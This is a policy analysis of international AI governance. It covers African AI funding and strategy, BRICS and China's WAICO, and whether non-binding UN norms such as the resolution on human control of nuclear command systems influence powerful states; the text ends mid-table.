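The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in Nairobi, as allAfrica's *African Development Bank, UNDP and Partners Launch the Ai 10 Billion Initiative* (2026) reports. They want to raise $1 billion a year, starting with five countries and reaching 20 by the end of 2027. In each country they will first study where AI could raise productivity and then prepare projects for investors. iAfrica's *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*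 says the initiative is meant to coordinate existing capital, and that Africa needs $130 billion to $170 billion a year for infrastructure, so the annual target is less than 1% of the need. The jobs forecast has fallen from up to 40 million at the launch to 25 million, without explanation. In *Africa's $10 billion AI bet* (2026), the South African commentator Sesona Mdlokovana supported the plan but concluded that it would not be enough on its own.

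The Emirates' programme is the only one of the three with reported spending. The three have combined targets of $71 billion, of which a little over $100 million is being deployed, or about one dollar in 700. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the two larger plans run to 2030 and 2035, but it shows that the announcements are a poor guide to what will arrive.

Plans for new funds keep appearing anyway. East African governments have agreed to set up a regional one. In November 2026 Akinwumi Adesina, the former president of the African Development Bank, proposed another worth $10 billion, as part of a wider $50 billion plan (Whitehead (2026), in *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*). Morocco plans its own $256 million fund for start-ups (Whitehead (2026), in *Morocco Plans $256m Fund for AI Startups*), which it can budget for without waiting for 51 other governments.

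### Outside money and advice

Outsiders helped at almost every stage. UNESCO gave the Commission technical support, and the strategy repeatedly recommends UNESCO's tools, such as its method for assessing the ethical effects of an AI system. The drafters also cited European, British and Canadian approaches to AI law as examples of emerging best practice. The Gates Foundation backed the Kigali declaration. UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union, the EU and the World Bank, as well as the African Union, support Mozambique's draft strategy, according to The Independent's *Mozambique moves to govern AI as more African states build laws* (2026).

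The strategy's reliance on foreign frameworks, funds and machines fits awkwardly with the Union's rhetoric. The Bennett School (2025) at Cambridge found that the Union's policy documents consistently reject imported ethics and regulatory "mimicry". *TWAILing AI Governance*, by Miracle Okoth Okumu Mudeyi and Jake Okechukwu Effoduh (2025), compares the dominance of English-language models and the Global South's exclusion from rule-making to colonial rule. It argues that new technology hubs in developing countries are promising but do not by themselves end this dominance. By that standard, the strategy can make Africa a better-equipped user of AI while the important decisions are still made elsewhere.

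Outside advice probably influenced the strategy's methods more than its priorities. Farming, health, education and African culture were already central to Agenda 2063, the Union's long-term development plan, and most of the contributors named in the strategy worked for African institutions. UNESCO also hardly acts on behalf of the dominant state in AI, since its members, including African states, unanimously adopted its AI ethics recommendation in 2021.

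Funding has more influence once governments start buying AI systems. The Emirates' programme runs through an export-finance office that lends to support Emirati exporters, sometimes directly to the governments that buy from them. Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026) reports that an official at the office told an Abu Dhabi forum it had received inquiries worth more than $1 billion. African governments may get useful systems this way, but the loan determines who supplies them.

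The Union's partnership with Google raises a subtler difficulty. Google is to train African public officials in AI, and TechTrendsKE's *The African Union Turns to Google on AI as Global Investment Accelerates* points out that such officials write procurement rules and draft digital strategies. They need the training to deal with AI companies competently, but it may also make them more familiar with Google's products than with other companies' products.

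### Negotiating together and separately

Defenders of the strategy value it partly for its effect abroad. In *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, the legal scholar Chiara Spiniello (2026) treats it as a way to agree priorities before international negotiations reach their final stages. African diplomats can then arrive with a common text, including those from small missions that could never write their own. Spiniello rejects the common picture of African states as recipients of European rules, American platforms and Chinese infrastructure. Shikoh Gitau, the head of Qhala, a Kenyan company that helped organise the Kigali declaration, said the declaration would give Africa a leading role in global AI development (News Ghana's *Africa Launches Historic AI Governance Declaration* (2025)). The declaration commits its signatories to national policies in line with the strategy, according to Digital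 Policy Alert's *Delegates at the Global AI Summit on Africa signed the Africa Declaration*.

The Global Digital Compact is the best example of African states acting together on AI. The Executive Council adopted their joint position, the African Digital Compact, only two months before the UN summit. The UN text was far advanced by then, so the African document could have had little effect on its basic shape. African states influenced the text mainly through diplomats in New York, such as Zambia's ambassador, who co-facilitated the talks. Their unity mattered most at the end, when they blocked Russia's last-minute amendment. This shows that African states can defend an agreement together, but the United States had not yet opposed the text, so it does not show that they can win an agreement from an unwilling power.

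African governments have mostly acquired computing power separately. Zambia chose Huawei, while Morocco and Egypt have each deepened partnerships on AI and cloud services. Google has opened an AI laboratory in Ghana. No government has to wait for a continental agreement before signing such a deal, and one that did could lose the investment to a neighbour. But a ministry negotiating alone can offer only its own market when it bargains over where the data will stay, who will run the machines and what happens if the supplier withdraws. The strategy mentions economies of scale from shared computing platforms but contains no plan for joint purchasing.

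Africa also has little influence over foreign rules. The Lawyers Hub study concluded that African regulators had become much more capable without gaining a meaningful say in global AI rules. About 45 African countries have data protection laws, and 39 have working authorities to enforce them, up from fewer than 10 in 2015. Yet the EU wrote its AI Act without African input, and an African company selling a high-risk system in Europe could face compliance costs above €400,000. Musoni and Mabika are more optimistic in *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules*, arguing that Africa became an active participant in AI governance debates in 2025, but they found that the summit between the African Union and the EU that November had limited results.

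African Business' *Africa stakes its claim in global AI governance* (2026) argues that Africa is moving towards shaping norms, citing the fact that a quarter of the countries working on AI at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are African. That is close to Africa's share of UN members, so it is good evidence that African countries are represented, but influence usually requires more. Tech Policy Press' *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices* argues that influence follows market size and control of infrastructure, which is why foreign companies obey European rules. Africa has about 1.5 billion people, but its market is split among dozens of separate legal systems.

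On the evidence so far, the strategy works mainly as development policy. It has given governments a common list of tasks, and some have begun them. It has not led the United States or China to change its conduct on chips, models or data, and it was hardly designed to. The African Group has shown in the UN tax negotiations that it can pursue a specific demand for years, and some member states have minerals that chipmakers need, but the strategy does not link African votes or minerals to any demand about AI. African researchers have made more specific requests. In its *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input*, the Global Center on AI Governance asked the UN dialogue for a global fund for computing in the Global South and for red lines grounded in human rights, ideally in a convention.

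Data protection laws are probably the most practical starting point for joint terms, because most African countries already have them and companies must comply with them to operate lawfully. If the 39 data protection authorities set the same conditions for sending personal data off the continent, a foreign AI company would have to accept them or lose access to personal data from most of Africa. The strategy's proposed instrument on data transfers is meant to ease transfers between African countries, but governments could extend it to transfers abroad when they review the strategy in 2027.

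## BRICS statements on AI and the role of China

Unlike the African Union, BRICS has no permanent staff to draft a common text and press governments to act on it, so its position on AI depends heavily on whichever member holds the chair. In 2025, with Brazil as chair, the leaders agreed a full statement on AI governance, and in 2026, with India as chair, they promised to carry it out. Meanwhile, China has founded an AI organisation in Shanghai, and at least seven of the eleven BRICS members, including China, have signed up to it.

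### How BRICS writes a statement

The chair picks the year's themes, hosts the meetings and circulates drafts. Officials known as sherpas, one for each leader, negotiate the text over several months. Ministers try to settle any remaining disagreements, and the leaders adopt the final text at their summit. India counted more than 400 meetings in 30 cities during its year as chair, including gatherings of experts and business people.

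BRICS works by consensus, so any member can strike out a sentence. Drafters usually respond to objections by using vaguer words or dropping the subject. If a meeting cannot agree on a joint text, the chair can publish a statement in its own name, as India did after the foreign ministers met in New Delhi on 14 and 15 May 2026 (reproduced on a law scholar's blog, lcbackerblog, 2026). AI does not seem to have caused the disagreement, because India's text still committed members to implementing the AI statement their leaders had agreed in Rio de Janeiro ten months earlier (NDTV, 2026).

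After a BRICS summit, no one in particular is responsible for results. Because no treaty or secretariat backs the promises made there, members can ignore them without penalty, and the next chair can set them aside.

### What the leaders agreed in Rio

BRICS foreign ministers set out their position on AI on 29 April 2025. CADE's *AI governance takes center stage as BRICS ministers sign new declaration* (2025) reports that they wanted countries to develop AI in line with national rules and the UN Charter, with respect for sovereignty and security. The leaders kept these ideas in the BRICS Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence, issued at their summit on 6 and 7 July. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, called it the group's first leaders' consensus document on AI governance. The statement covers only civilian AI, so the leaders avoided an argument about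 weapons, an issue on which their governments had split at the UN the year before.

The leaders put the UN at the centre of AI governance and promised to help get the Panel and the Dialogue working. They wrote that fragmentation and duplication of governance efforts "must be avoided at all costs". But they also accepted "complementary roles" for regional and other frameworks, so a government that wants a separate forum can still cite the statement in support.

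On sovereignty, the BRICS leaders asserted every country's right to write its own AI rules, build its own research capacity and protect its data. This position helps countries that want to regulate foreign AI companies. It also suits governments that want little outside scrutiny, although the leaders added a phrase about upholding fundamental rights.

They wanted developing countries to have fair and secure access to good data. Access would have to respect laws on privacy, intellectual property and national security, among others, which would give almost any holder of data legal grounds to refuse it.

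The leaders were more specific about copyright. They called for protection against unauthorised use by AI, fair payment for rights holders, and transparency about model inputs and outputs. They were more cautious about technology transfer, which they listed as one of several interests to balance against owners' rights and domestic law. Their statement omits the phrase "on mutually agreed terms", which developing countries had accepted twice at the UN in 2024. The omission is a small gain for the G77, but the leaders did not replace the phrase with a stronger claim.

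They also encouraged open-source development, "in line with national policies and priorities", and open foundation models that need fewer resources to run. They reasoned that researchers can inspect and adapt open systems. As in resolution 78/311, this language suits Chinese companies, but also a university in Addis Ababa that cannot pay for American models.

The leaders declared that every country has the right to benefit from AI, develop it and use it. They backed cooperation on access to "AI technology and critical components" and on removing barriers to finance, especially for low and middle-income countries. They did not specify an amount, deadline or lender. BRICS has its own bank, the New Development Bank, but the leaders mentioned only multilateral development banks in general.

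Near the end, the BRICS leaders turned to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. They warned that if a few actors controlled it, it could worsen inequality and create "new forms of technological dependence". This is as close as they came to complaining about an AI-dominant state, but they named no country and asked none to do anything. They also did not mention sanctions or export controls by name, although China, Iran and Russia are all subject to American ones. Other members had reason to be tactful, since President Trump had already threatened BRICS countries with tariffs.

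### What the leaders have carried out since

The New Delhi Declaration, which the leaders adopted on 12 September 2026, has 140 points on subjects from Security Council reform to submarine cables. In its AI passages, the leaders commit "to implement" the Rio statement. Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026) quotes a sentence about AI models misrepresenting knowledge and heritage that matches the Rio text almost word for word. The leaders also repeat the call for fair payment to rights holders, but add that it should take account of developing countries' priorities.

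The leaders now use new language, calling for cooperation towards a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem", and they pay much more attention to digital public infrastructure, such as shared systems for identity and payments. Neither Mint nor The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026) reports that they repeated the warning about AGI and dependence.

The promise to implement the statement came fourteen months after Rio, so some results should have been visible by then:

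| Subject in the Rio statement | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Getting the UN Panel and Dialogue working | Both operate, under a General Assembly resolution that the G77 helped to negotiate |
| A common position in international forums | At least six members voted for Russia's UN draft in November, but none joined Russia in sponsoring it |
| Finance for innovation | An incubator network exists, and a startup fund is under consideration |
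| Digital infrastructure | Members have proposed a shared repository and pilot projects |
| Connectivity | A task force has finished a brief on a BRICS submarine cable, and the feasibility study is still to come |
| Intellectual property | The leaders called for patent and copyright offices to cooperate more on AI |

The startup fund "remains conceptual" (Abrar, 2026, *Brics bets on AI, startups as India pushes innovation-led growth agenda*). Other follow-up consists of documents, such as a discussion paper on AI and the green economy. The group's science academies also issued the *Joint Statement for the BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026* (INSA, 2026), which repeats the complaint that a few countries and firms hold most AI capability. The China-BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Center is closer to an institution, but it existed before the Rio summit.

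Sandeep Shukla, a cybersecurity expert quoted in Hindustan Times' *Brics leaders vow crackdown on ‘scam compounds’*, complained that the declaration's cybercrime provisions are not binding and include no roadmap. The AI provisions have the same weaknesses, because the leaders repeated a commitment without assigning tasks or setting deadlines. The one clear success, the launch of the UN bodies, would almost certainly have happened without them.

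### Members with different interests

China is the only BRICS member that exports leading AI models, so it would benefit from rules that open markets to foreign AI and could be hurt by rules that force suppliers to share technology. Western sanctions have cut off Russia's legal supply of advanced chips since 2022, and Russia wants as many forums as possible where it is not isolated. Its government has accepted the agreement that created China's new AI organisation, according to the regional news agency Tatar-inform.

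India and the United Arab Emirates both have interests at stake in their relations with the United States. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reports that India joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals, in February 2026. India also declined to join China's organisation. An opinion piece, The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), suggested that security concerns and India's alignments might explain the decision, and warned that India risked isolation while chairing a group most of whose members seemed to be moving the other way. The Emirates need American chips for their data centres. According to a July headline in MITSMR Middle East (2026), Washington relaxed its chip curbs for them after they supported it in the conflict with Iran, a fellow BRICS member.

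Brazil wants to regulate AI, and in December 2024 its Senate passed a bill that would make developers pay for copyrighted works they use in training. Brazil also keeps contacts with both China and the G7. It was a founding member of China's organisation in July 2026, a month after France invited it to the G7 summit, where leaders had lunch with the heads of American AI companies. India and Egypt were also guests.

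BRICS members can still agree on a common statement, because they can all support access, sovereignty and a role for the UN, but going further is hard. If BRICS demanded that Washington lift its chip controls, the Emirates and India would lose goodwill there, and a demand for compulsory technology transfer would apply to Chinese companies as well as American ones.

### Whose wording prevailed

Brazil, as chair, got most of its wording into the Rio statement. The statement's passage on paying rights holders closely resembles Brazil's own AI bill and could cost Chinese developers money, so China evidently did not dictate the text.

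A year later the emphasis moved to India's priorities. "Self-reliant" is a slogan of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's government, and India has promoted digital public infrastructure abroad for years. The main AI paragraph covers access to AI resources, energy efficiency, science, trustworthy systems, and economic growth and social good. These topics were close to the themes of the AI Impact Summit India hosted in February 2026.

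China has had more success getting its language into BRICS statements than getting BRICS to endorse its institutions. Its slogan "AI for good and for all" does not appear in the Rio statement. By September 2025 the foreign ministers had used it in a joint statement, at a meeting that India chaired, according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance*. In New Delhi the leaders applied the phrase to the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. According to The Tribune, they congratulated India on its summit but only acknowledged China's conference. None of the AI passages in Mint or The Tribune mentions the organisation that China and 28 other states had founded in Shanghai two months earlier. India, which had refused to join, could have vetoed an endorsement.

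Russia and Iran got the least from the AI texts, since the Rio statement mentions neither the sanctions against them nor military AI. Poorer members such as Ethiopia got recognition of their needs but no commitments from richer members. Members are equal only in that each can block a consensus text. The chair chooses the starting draft, and China will be chair in 2027.

### China's own channels

Since 2023 China has advanced its ideas on AI through its own initiatives, including UN resolution 78/311, rather than relying on BRICS. China and Zambia set up the Group of Friends on AI capacity-building, an informal caucus of UN delegations. Such groups take no binding decisions, but they let the organisers test ideas on sympathetic diplomats before a text reaches the G77 or the full Assembly. In October 2026 China published a progress report on its capacity-building plan at a forum in Xiong'an,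 according to a Hindi-language report by China Radio International.

On 26 July 2025, nineteen days after the Rio summit ended, China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference. Its thirteen points included support for the UN's Panel and Dialogue, open-source cooperation and help for developing countries. The same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* reports that he warned of an AI "monopoly" and offered training, joint research and shared open models. China and its BRICS partners had just agreed that duplication was to be avoided at all costs. China could argue that WAICO would complement the UN, though founders of separate forums commonly make that claim.

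Unlike BRICS, WAICO has a founding treaty, which representatives of 29 countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to expand cooperation, widen access to AI technologies and services, and promote safe and ethical AI, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026).

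The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization included Russia, Pakistan, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Malaysia (Outlook Business, *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*), as well as Ethiopia, Kazakhstan and Venezuela (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). Ten of the founders were African states, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. On 31 July seven more countries signed, including Iran, Vietnam, Togo, Sudan and Tanzania (Fudan University, 2026). By mid-August the organization had 38 members. These were about a fifth of UN member states and included at least 13 of the 54 African states.

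A state that signs the treaty takes on its obligations only when it ratifies or accepts the text under its own law. China was the first signatory to do so. The Standing Committee of its National People's Congress ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, in a decision that Beijing Daily published. Three days later, according to Xinhua, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China would press ahead with getting the organisation running, so WAICO was not yet fully operating. Guo also put the number of founding members at 38, the same as in August. Unless China counts later arrivals separately, membership had stopped growing.

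China sought to associate the UN with WAICO. Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing and, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. He added that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", a warning that could also apply to China. China Economic Review, citing the Chinese magazine Caixin, described the organisation as an effort to shape AI governance outside the UN system.

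The conference also produced an action plan for AI cooperation and another on ethics, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). In the conference's most concrete offer, President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training and seminar places for developing countries over five years, as well as centres for AI applications with members of BRICS, the African Union and two Asian groupings. If China shared the places equally among the other G77 countries, each would get seven or eight a year.

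### Whether China is a real alternative

Supporters of WAICO argue that it gives the Global South a stronger voice, as Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) puts it. A better argument is that having two suppliers is safer than having one. Financial Express reported that on 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and that Anthropic said it had to restrict foreign nationals' access. Even a brief interruption would worry a ministry that had built a service on one of those models. The ministry would lose less if it could move to a Chinese model, especially an open one it had already downloaded.

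How much this helps a country depends on what it needs. Analysts interviewed by Reuters and quoted in Financial Express divided AI power into four layers: access to chips, the ability to train models, access to finished models and influence over standards. China can offer little help with chips, because Huawei's output is small and China's own companies want most of it. It offers some help with training models, mainly through courses and joint research, and is a strong alternative for finished models. WAICO is meant to provide influence over standards but has not yet had time to do so.

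The shortage of chips also limits how useful an open model is. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte per parameter, its weights alone would fill the memory of about twenty Nvidia H200 chips. A country without such chips has to rent them, often from an American or Chinese cloud company, or use a smaller model.

Critics argue that China would replace poorer countries' dependence on American technology with dependence on its own, and use their votes to do it. The claim about dependence is largely right for countries that buy whole systems. A government that runs its services in a Huawei data centre needs Huawei for repairs, upgrades and replacement chips, much as another needs Nvidia and Microsoft. The BRICS statements do not protect countries against this. In Rio the leaders warned about concentration in general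 but did not ask China for any commitments, such as keeping its models open or continuing to supply a customer after a political dispute.

The charge about votes is harder to support. China does gain from speaking for the Global South: Xi presented WAICO as an answer to its call, and a Chinese paper submitted to a UN meeting in July 2026 made respect for "digital sovereignty" a central principle, according to *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). But China has little control over developing countries' decisions, even when they use its offers. In the November vote on Russia's draft, its partner Zambia abstained, as did dozens of other developing countries. India, a fellow BRICS member, stayed out of WAICO and lost nothing obvious by it.

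Several countries are openly taking part in both camps. Kazakhstan, a BRICS partner country, joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement in July, when its president praised China's leadership. According to Tanner and colleagues, Costa Rica and El Salvador, whose ambassadors had led UN work on the Panel and the Dialogue, joined Pax Silica at the same June summit. The United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement there supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

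By August Washington was reportedly drafting a letter to the countries that had signed the statement, warning them against initiatives whose requirements it considered incompatible with its own. Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said China opposed "forcing countries to take sides" (Sajid, 2026, *China says nations free to choose AI models*). The planned letter is the best evidence that the Chinese alternative matters to the United States, which would have no reason to warn its partners against an organisation it considered harmless. But the smaller countries would have to give something up, and the letter offered no change in American chip controls or prices.

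## Whether non-binding norms change a powerful state's behaviour

Most of what the coalitions have produced on AI, from the General Assembly's resolutions to the BRICS leaders' statement, is not binding. Its defenders usually hope that governments will gradually make a norm, or standard of proper conduct, embarrassing or damaging to break by repeating it. It is unclear whether this works on a state that can withstand embarrassment. The best evidence comes from older campaigns at the UN and from one AI norm that the dominant states have themselves endorsed, which is that people, not machines, must control nuclear weapons.

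### How a norm spreads

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink gave the standard account of how international norms develop in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). A few advocates begin by describing an accepted practice as wrong. Campaigners against landmines, for example, talked less about military tactics than about the farmers and children whom mines maim years after a war. Advocates need an organisation to work from, such as a charity or a UN agency, and they have to win over governments one at a time.

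Once enough governments have accepted a norm, the rest start to follow. Finnemore and Sikkink found that this rarely happens before about a third of the world's states have accepted it. It also matters which states they are, because some norms cannot achieve their purpose without particular countries. After this tipping point, governments accept the norm largely because others have. They want to be respected abroad, and they start having to explain why they haven't accepted it.

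Eventually officials, soldiers and judges stop debating the norm. By then, legislatures have written it into law and professionals learn it in their training. Few governments today feel a need to justify letting women vote, which was once a radical demand.

Many norms never gain acceptance, and even accepted ones can weaken. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) describes how Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which were leaving the landmine treaty, abstained on the UN General Assembly resolution supporting it, citing their defence needs and the threat from Russia.

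### How a norm can reach a dominant state

A majority in the General Assembly cannot punish the United States, so a norm has to work through people whose decisions matter there. It has done so in several ways:

- Voters and legislators can take it up. The Assembly first called for sanctions against apartheid South Africa in 1962. In 1986, after years of campaigning by Americans, Congress imposed them over President Reagan's veto.
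- Courts can apply it. In 1980 a US appeals court let a Paraguayan family sue a Paraguayan policeman for torture, citing Assembly declarations as evidence that international law forbids it. The Supreme Court has since made such suits much harder to bring.
- Allies can refuse to cooperate with a state that breaks it. New Zealand closed its ports to nuclear-armed ships in the 1980s, but Washington suspended its defence guarantee to New Zealand and kept its policy.
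- Firms can find that breaking it is bad for business. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped producing them in 2016, although the United States had never joined the treaty banning them. It blamed falling orders and a political climate that made foreign sales hard to approve.
- Leaders can worry about their country's reputation. This is probably the weakest influence on the present American government, which has been willing to lose UN votes almost alone.

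The successes took years and depended on Americans or foreign customers who cared about the issue. In AI, the most promising of these routes for developing countries is through the companies, because they want customers almost everywhere.

### When a resolution becomes evidence of law

A resolution can also contribute to customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states in general. A practice becomes a customary rule only if states generally follow it and do so because they believe the law requires it, a belief that lawyers call *opinio juris*. Governments' votes on a resolution can be evidence of that belief.

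In its 1996 opinion on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, wrote that General Assembly resolutions "may sometimes have normative value" even though they do not bind states. To decide whether a particular resolution does, a court has to look at its content, the conditions in which the Assembly adopted it and whether states regard it as law. A series of resolutions can show states gradually coming to regard a rule as law.

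The judges then applied this test to the Assembly's resolutions since 1961 that declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal. Several had passed with "substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions". The judges took the resolutions as a sign of deep concern but not as proof of a legal rule. They noted that a group of powerful states still relied on nuclear deterrence. The judges found that using nuclear weapons would generally break the law of war, but could not say whether this held when a state's survival was at stake.

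By this reasoning, a large majority is not enough if the states whose conduct is at issue vote no. A state that objects consistently while a rule is forming can also claim an exemption from it. The nuclear powers protect themselves this way. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), also delivered for Britain and the United States, the three governments rejected any argument that the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons "in any way contributes to" customary law. That they keep repeating this suggests they see some risk that it could.

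The Assembly's 2025 resolution following up the 1996 opinion still met opposition, passing by 127 votes to 35, with 16 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will. Powerful states are also trying to limit what courts can do. In a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin pledged to uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts. Jonathan Eyal, an analyst at a London defence institute, told Reuters that "the big powers dictate, the small powers suffer" and that this pushback against the courts was the declaration's most interesting aspect (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

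### Three precedents

Developing countries have used their majority to press for a new norm many times. Three of the largest efforts had very different results:

| Text | Vote | Position of the states that had to change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration on colonial independence, 1960 | 89 to 0, 9 abstaining | The main colonial powers abstained | Most colonies were independent by 1980 |
| New International Economic Order, 1974 | Declaration adopted without a vote; companion charter passed by 120 to 6, 10 abstaining | Rich states stated reservations, then voted no or abstained on the charter | Some trade preferences, but no general change in economic rules |
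| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | 122 to 1, 1 abstaining | Every nuclear-armed state stayed away | 75 parties by 2026, none with nuclear weapons |

In 1960, 43 African and Asian states sponsored a UN General Assembly declaration that all peoples have a right to self-determination, and that a territory's lack of preparation was no excuse for delaying independence. Britain, France, Portugal and the United States were among the nine states that abstained. The next year, the Assembly set up a committee to press for results. In 2019 the International Court of Justice treated the declaration as a statement of customary law, noting that no state had voted against it. The case concerned the Chagos Islands, which Britain had separated from Mauritius before Mauritius became independent. Britain at first rejected the court's opinion, but in 2025 it signed a treaty to hand over the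 islands while keeping the military base there. British ministers said they feared that further legal rulings could threaten the base.

Power and interest explain much of the retreat from empire. The Second World War had weakened the European powers, colonial wars were expensive, and both the United States and the Soviet Union had reasons to want the old empires gone. Seventeen African countries became independent in 1960 before the Assembly voted, so the declaration at most sped up a process already under way.

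These explanations account less well for the form the retreat took. Weakened empires could have kept small or profitable territories, or handed power to local settlers. When white settlers in Rhodesia declared independence in 1965 to avoid majority rule, no state recognised them. Islands that British officials had once thought too small to govern themselves became sovereign states. In *Argument and Change in World Politics* (2002), the political scientist Neta Crawford argues that colonial rule became too expensive partly because people had come to see it as illegitimate, which encouraged resistance in the colonies and opposition at home. It seems that interest explains most of the timing, and that the norm helps explain why independence became the only acceptable outcome. The resolution also had the support of millions of people in the colonies who could make foreign rule unworkable, whereas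 no comparable group can do that to a country's lead in chips.

The New International Economic Order was closer to what the G77 now wants on AI. Developing countries, encouraged by the oil producers' success in raising prices, asked for better terms for their raw materials, control over foreign companies and easier access to technology. The General Assembly adopted a declaration on the new order without a vote in May 1974, but the United States and other rich countries immediately stated reservations. That December, six of them voted against a charter of states' economic rights and duties. This split affected a 1977 arbitration, in which René-Jean Dupuy had to decide what Libya owed two American oil companies whose assets it had nationalised. He declined to treat the charter's rules on nationalisation as law because the industrial market economies had not accepted them, and relied instead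 on an older resolution that both rich and developing countries had supported.

UN talks on a code of conduct for technology transfer began in 1976 and collapsed in 1985. By then, a debt crisis had left many developing countries dependent on the lenders they had hoped to challenge. Developing countries kept the permanent legal basis for preferential tariffs that trading states had agreed in 1979, but rich countries could decide how much to offer.

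Unlike either earlier text, the nuclear ban is a treaty that binds its parties. It has passed Finnemore and Sikkink's rough threshold, with 39% of UN members as parties, but it fails their other condition because the nine states that own the weapons have not joined. All nine boycotted the treaty's first review conference, which ended in New York on 4 December 2026. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the Assembly's president said the total is expected to grow (UA.News, 2026, *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN*). Spending on nuclear arsenals rose by 19% in 2025 to $118.8 billion, according to campaigners' figures in Karim (2026), *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*.

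Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said the conference had still influenced the nuclear powers. As evidence, she said that Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and that France had expanded compensation for test victims that week (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure*, 2026). The timing fits, but veterans and victims had campaigned in both countries for decades, and neither government would have admitted a link. If the conference did help, it led to a concession for people harmed by past tests but did not affect the weapons themselves.

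Some demands were also easier for governments to meet than others. Colonial powers faced one clear request that many were already willing to grant, while the 1974 programme asked rich states to pay for many changes at once, and the nuclear ban asks governments to give up what they consider their ultimate protection. Finnemore and Sikkink add that norms against bodily harm to vulnerable people tend to spread most easily. By these standards, a demand for compulsory transfer of AI technology has poor prospects, while a demand that machines not decide to kill has better ones.

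### Resolution 80/23

Mexico put such a demand to the Assembly in October 2025. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta tabled the draft with it, according to the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). All six are parties to the nuclear ban treaty, and nuclear tests harmed people in Kazakhstan and Kiribati. The sponsors were a coalition of disarmament advocates rather than the G77, but most of the votes for the draft came from developing countries.

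The draft concerned nuclear command, control and communications, the network of sensors, computers and links through which leaders learn of an attack and send orders to their forces. In the adopted text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), member states demand that humans keep control and oversight of these systems. They urge the nuclear powers to publish policies under which AI will not initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons, and to explain how they apply them. They also warn that AI could leave leaders less time to decide and produce false or misleading information.

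The Assembly passed it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

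The states that criticised the draft did not object to human control itself. Britain, France and the United States told the committee that the draft did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits, while repeating their own commitment to human control. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the issue before the nuclear powers had done so, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Pakistan argued that the text ignored risks outside command systems and differences between nuclear states. Nobody asked for a separate vote on the central demand. Opponents forced separate votes on only two other paragraphs, one listing AI's technical flaws and the other putting the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

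The effort to keep the subject off the agenda supports the argument by analysts at RSIS that the nuclear powers opposed the text because even a non-binding resolution can create expectations about their conduct. The American vote against it is weak evidence by itself, because the United States was opposing many UN texts that autumn. Britain and France also declined to support several other texts on nuclear weapons, but they did not oppose the Assembly's broader resolution on military AI. They probably objected less to UN work on AI than to other states setting terms for their nuclear weapons.

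By the test of the 1996 opinion, the resolution is poor evidence of a legal rule, because the states it addresses opposed it or abstained. However, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that they support human control, so their declared policy matches the majority's demand. They describe this as a policy or a commitment, not a legal duty, and a customary rule would require them to accept that they have no right to change that policy.

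### Who moved whom

The nuclear powers' statements on human control, most of them collected in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, show who adopted the idea first:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | A US national commission recommends that key states promise that only humans can authorise nuclear use |
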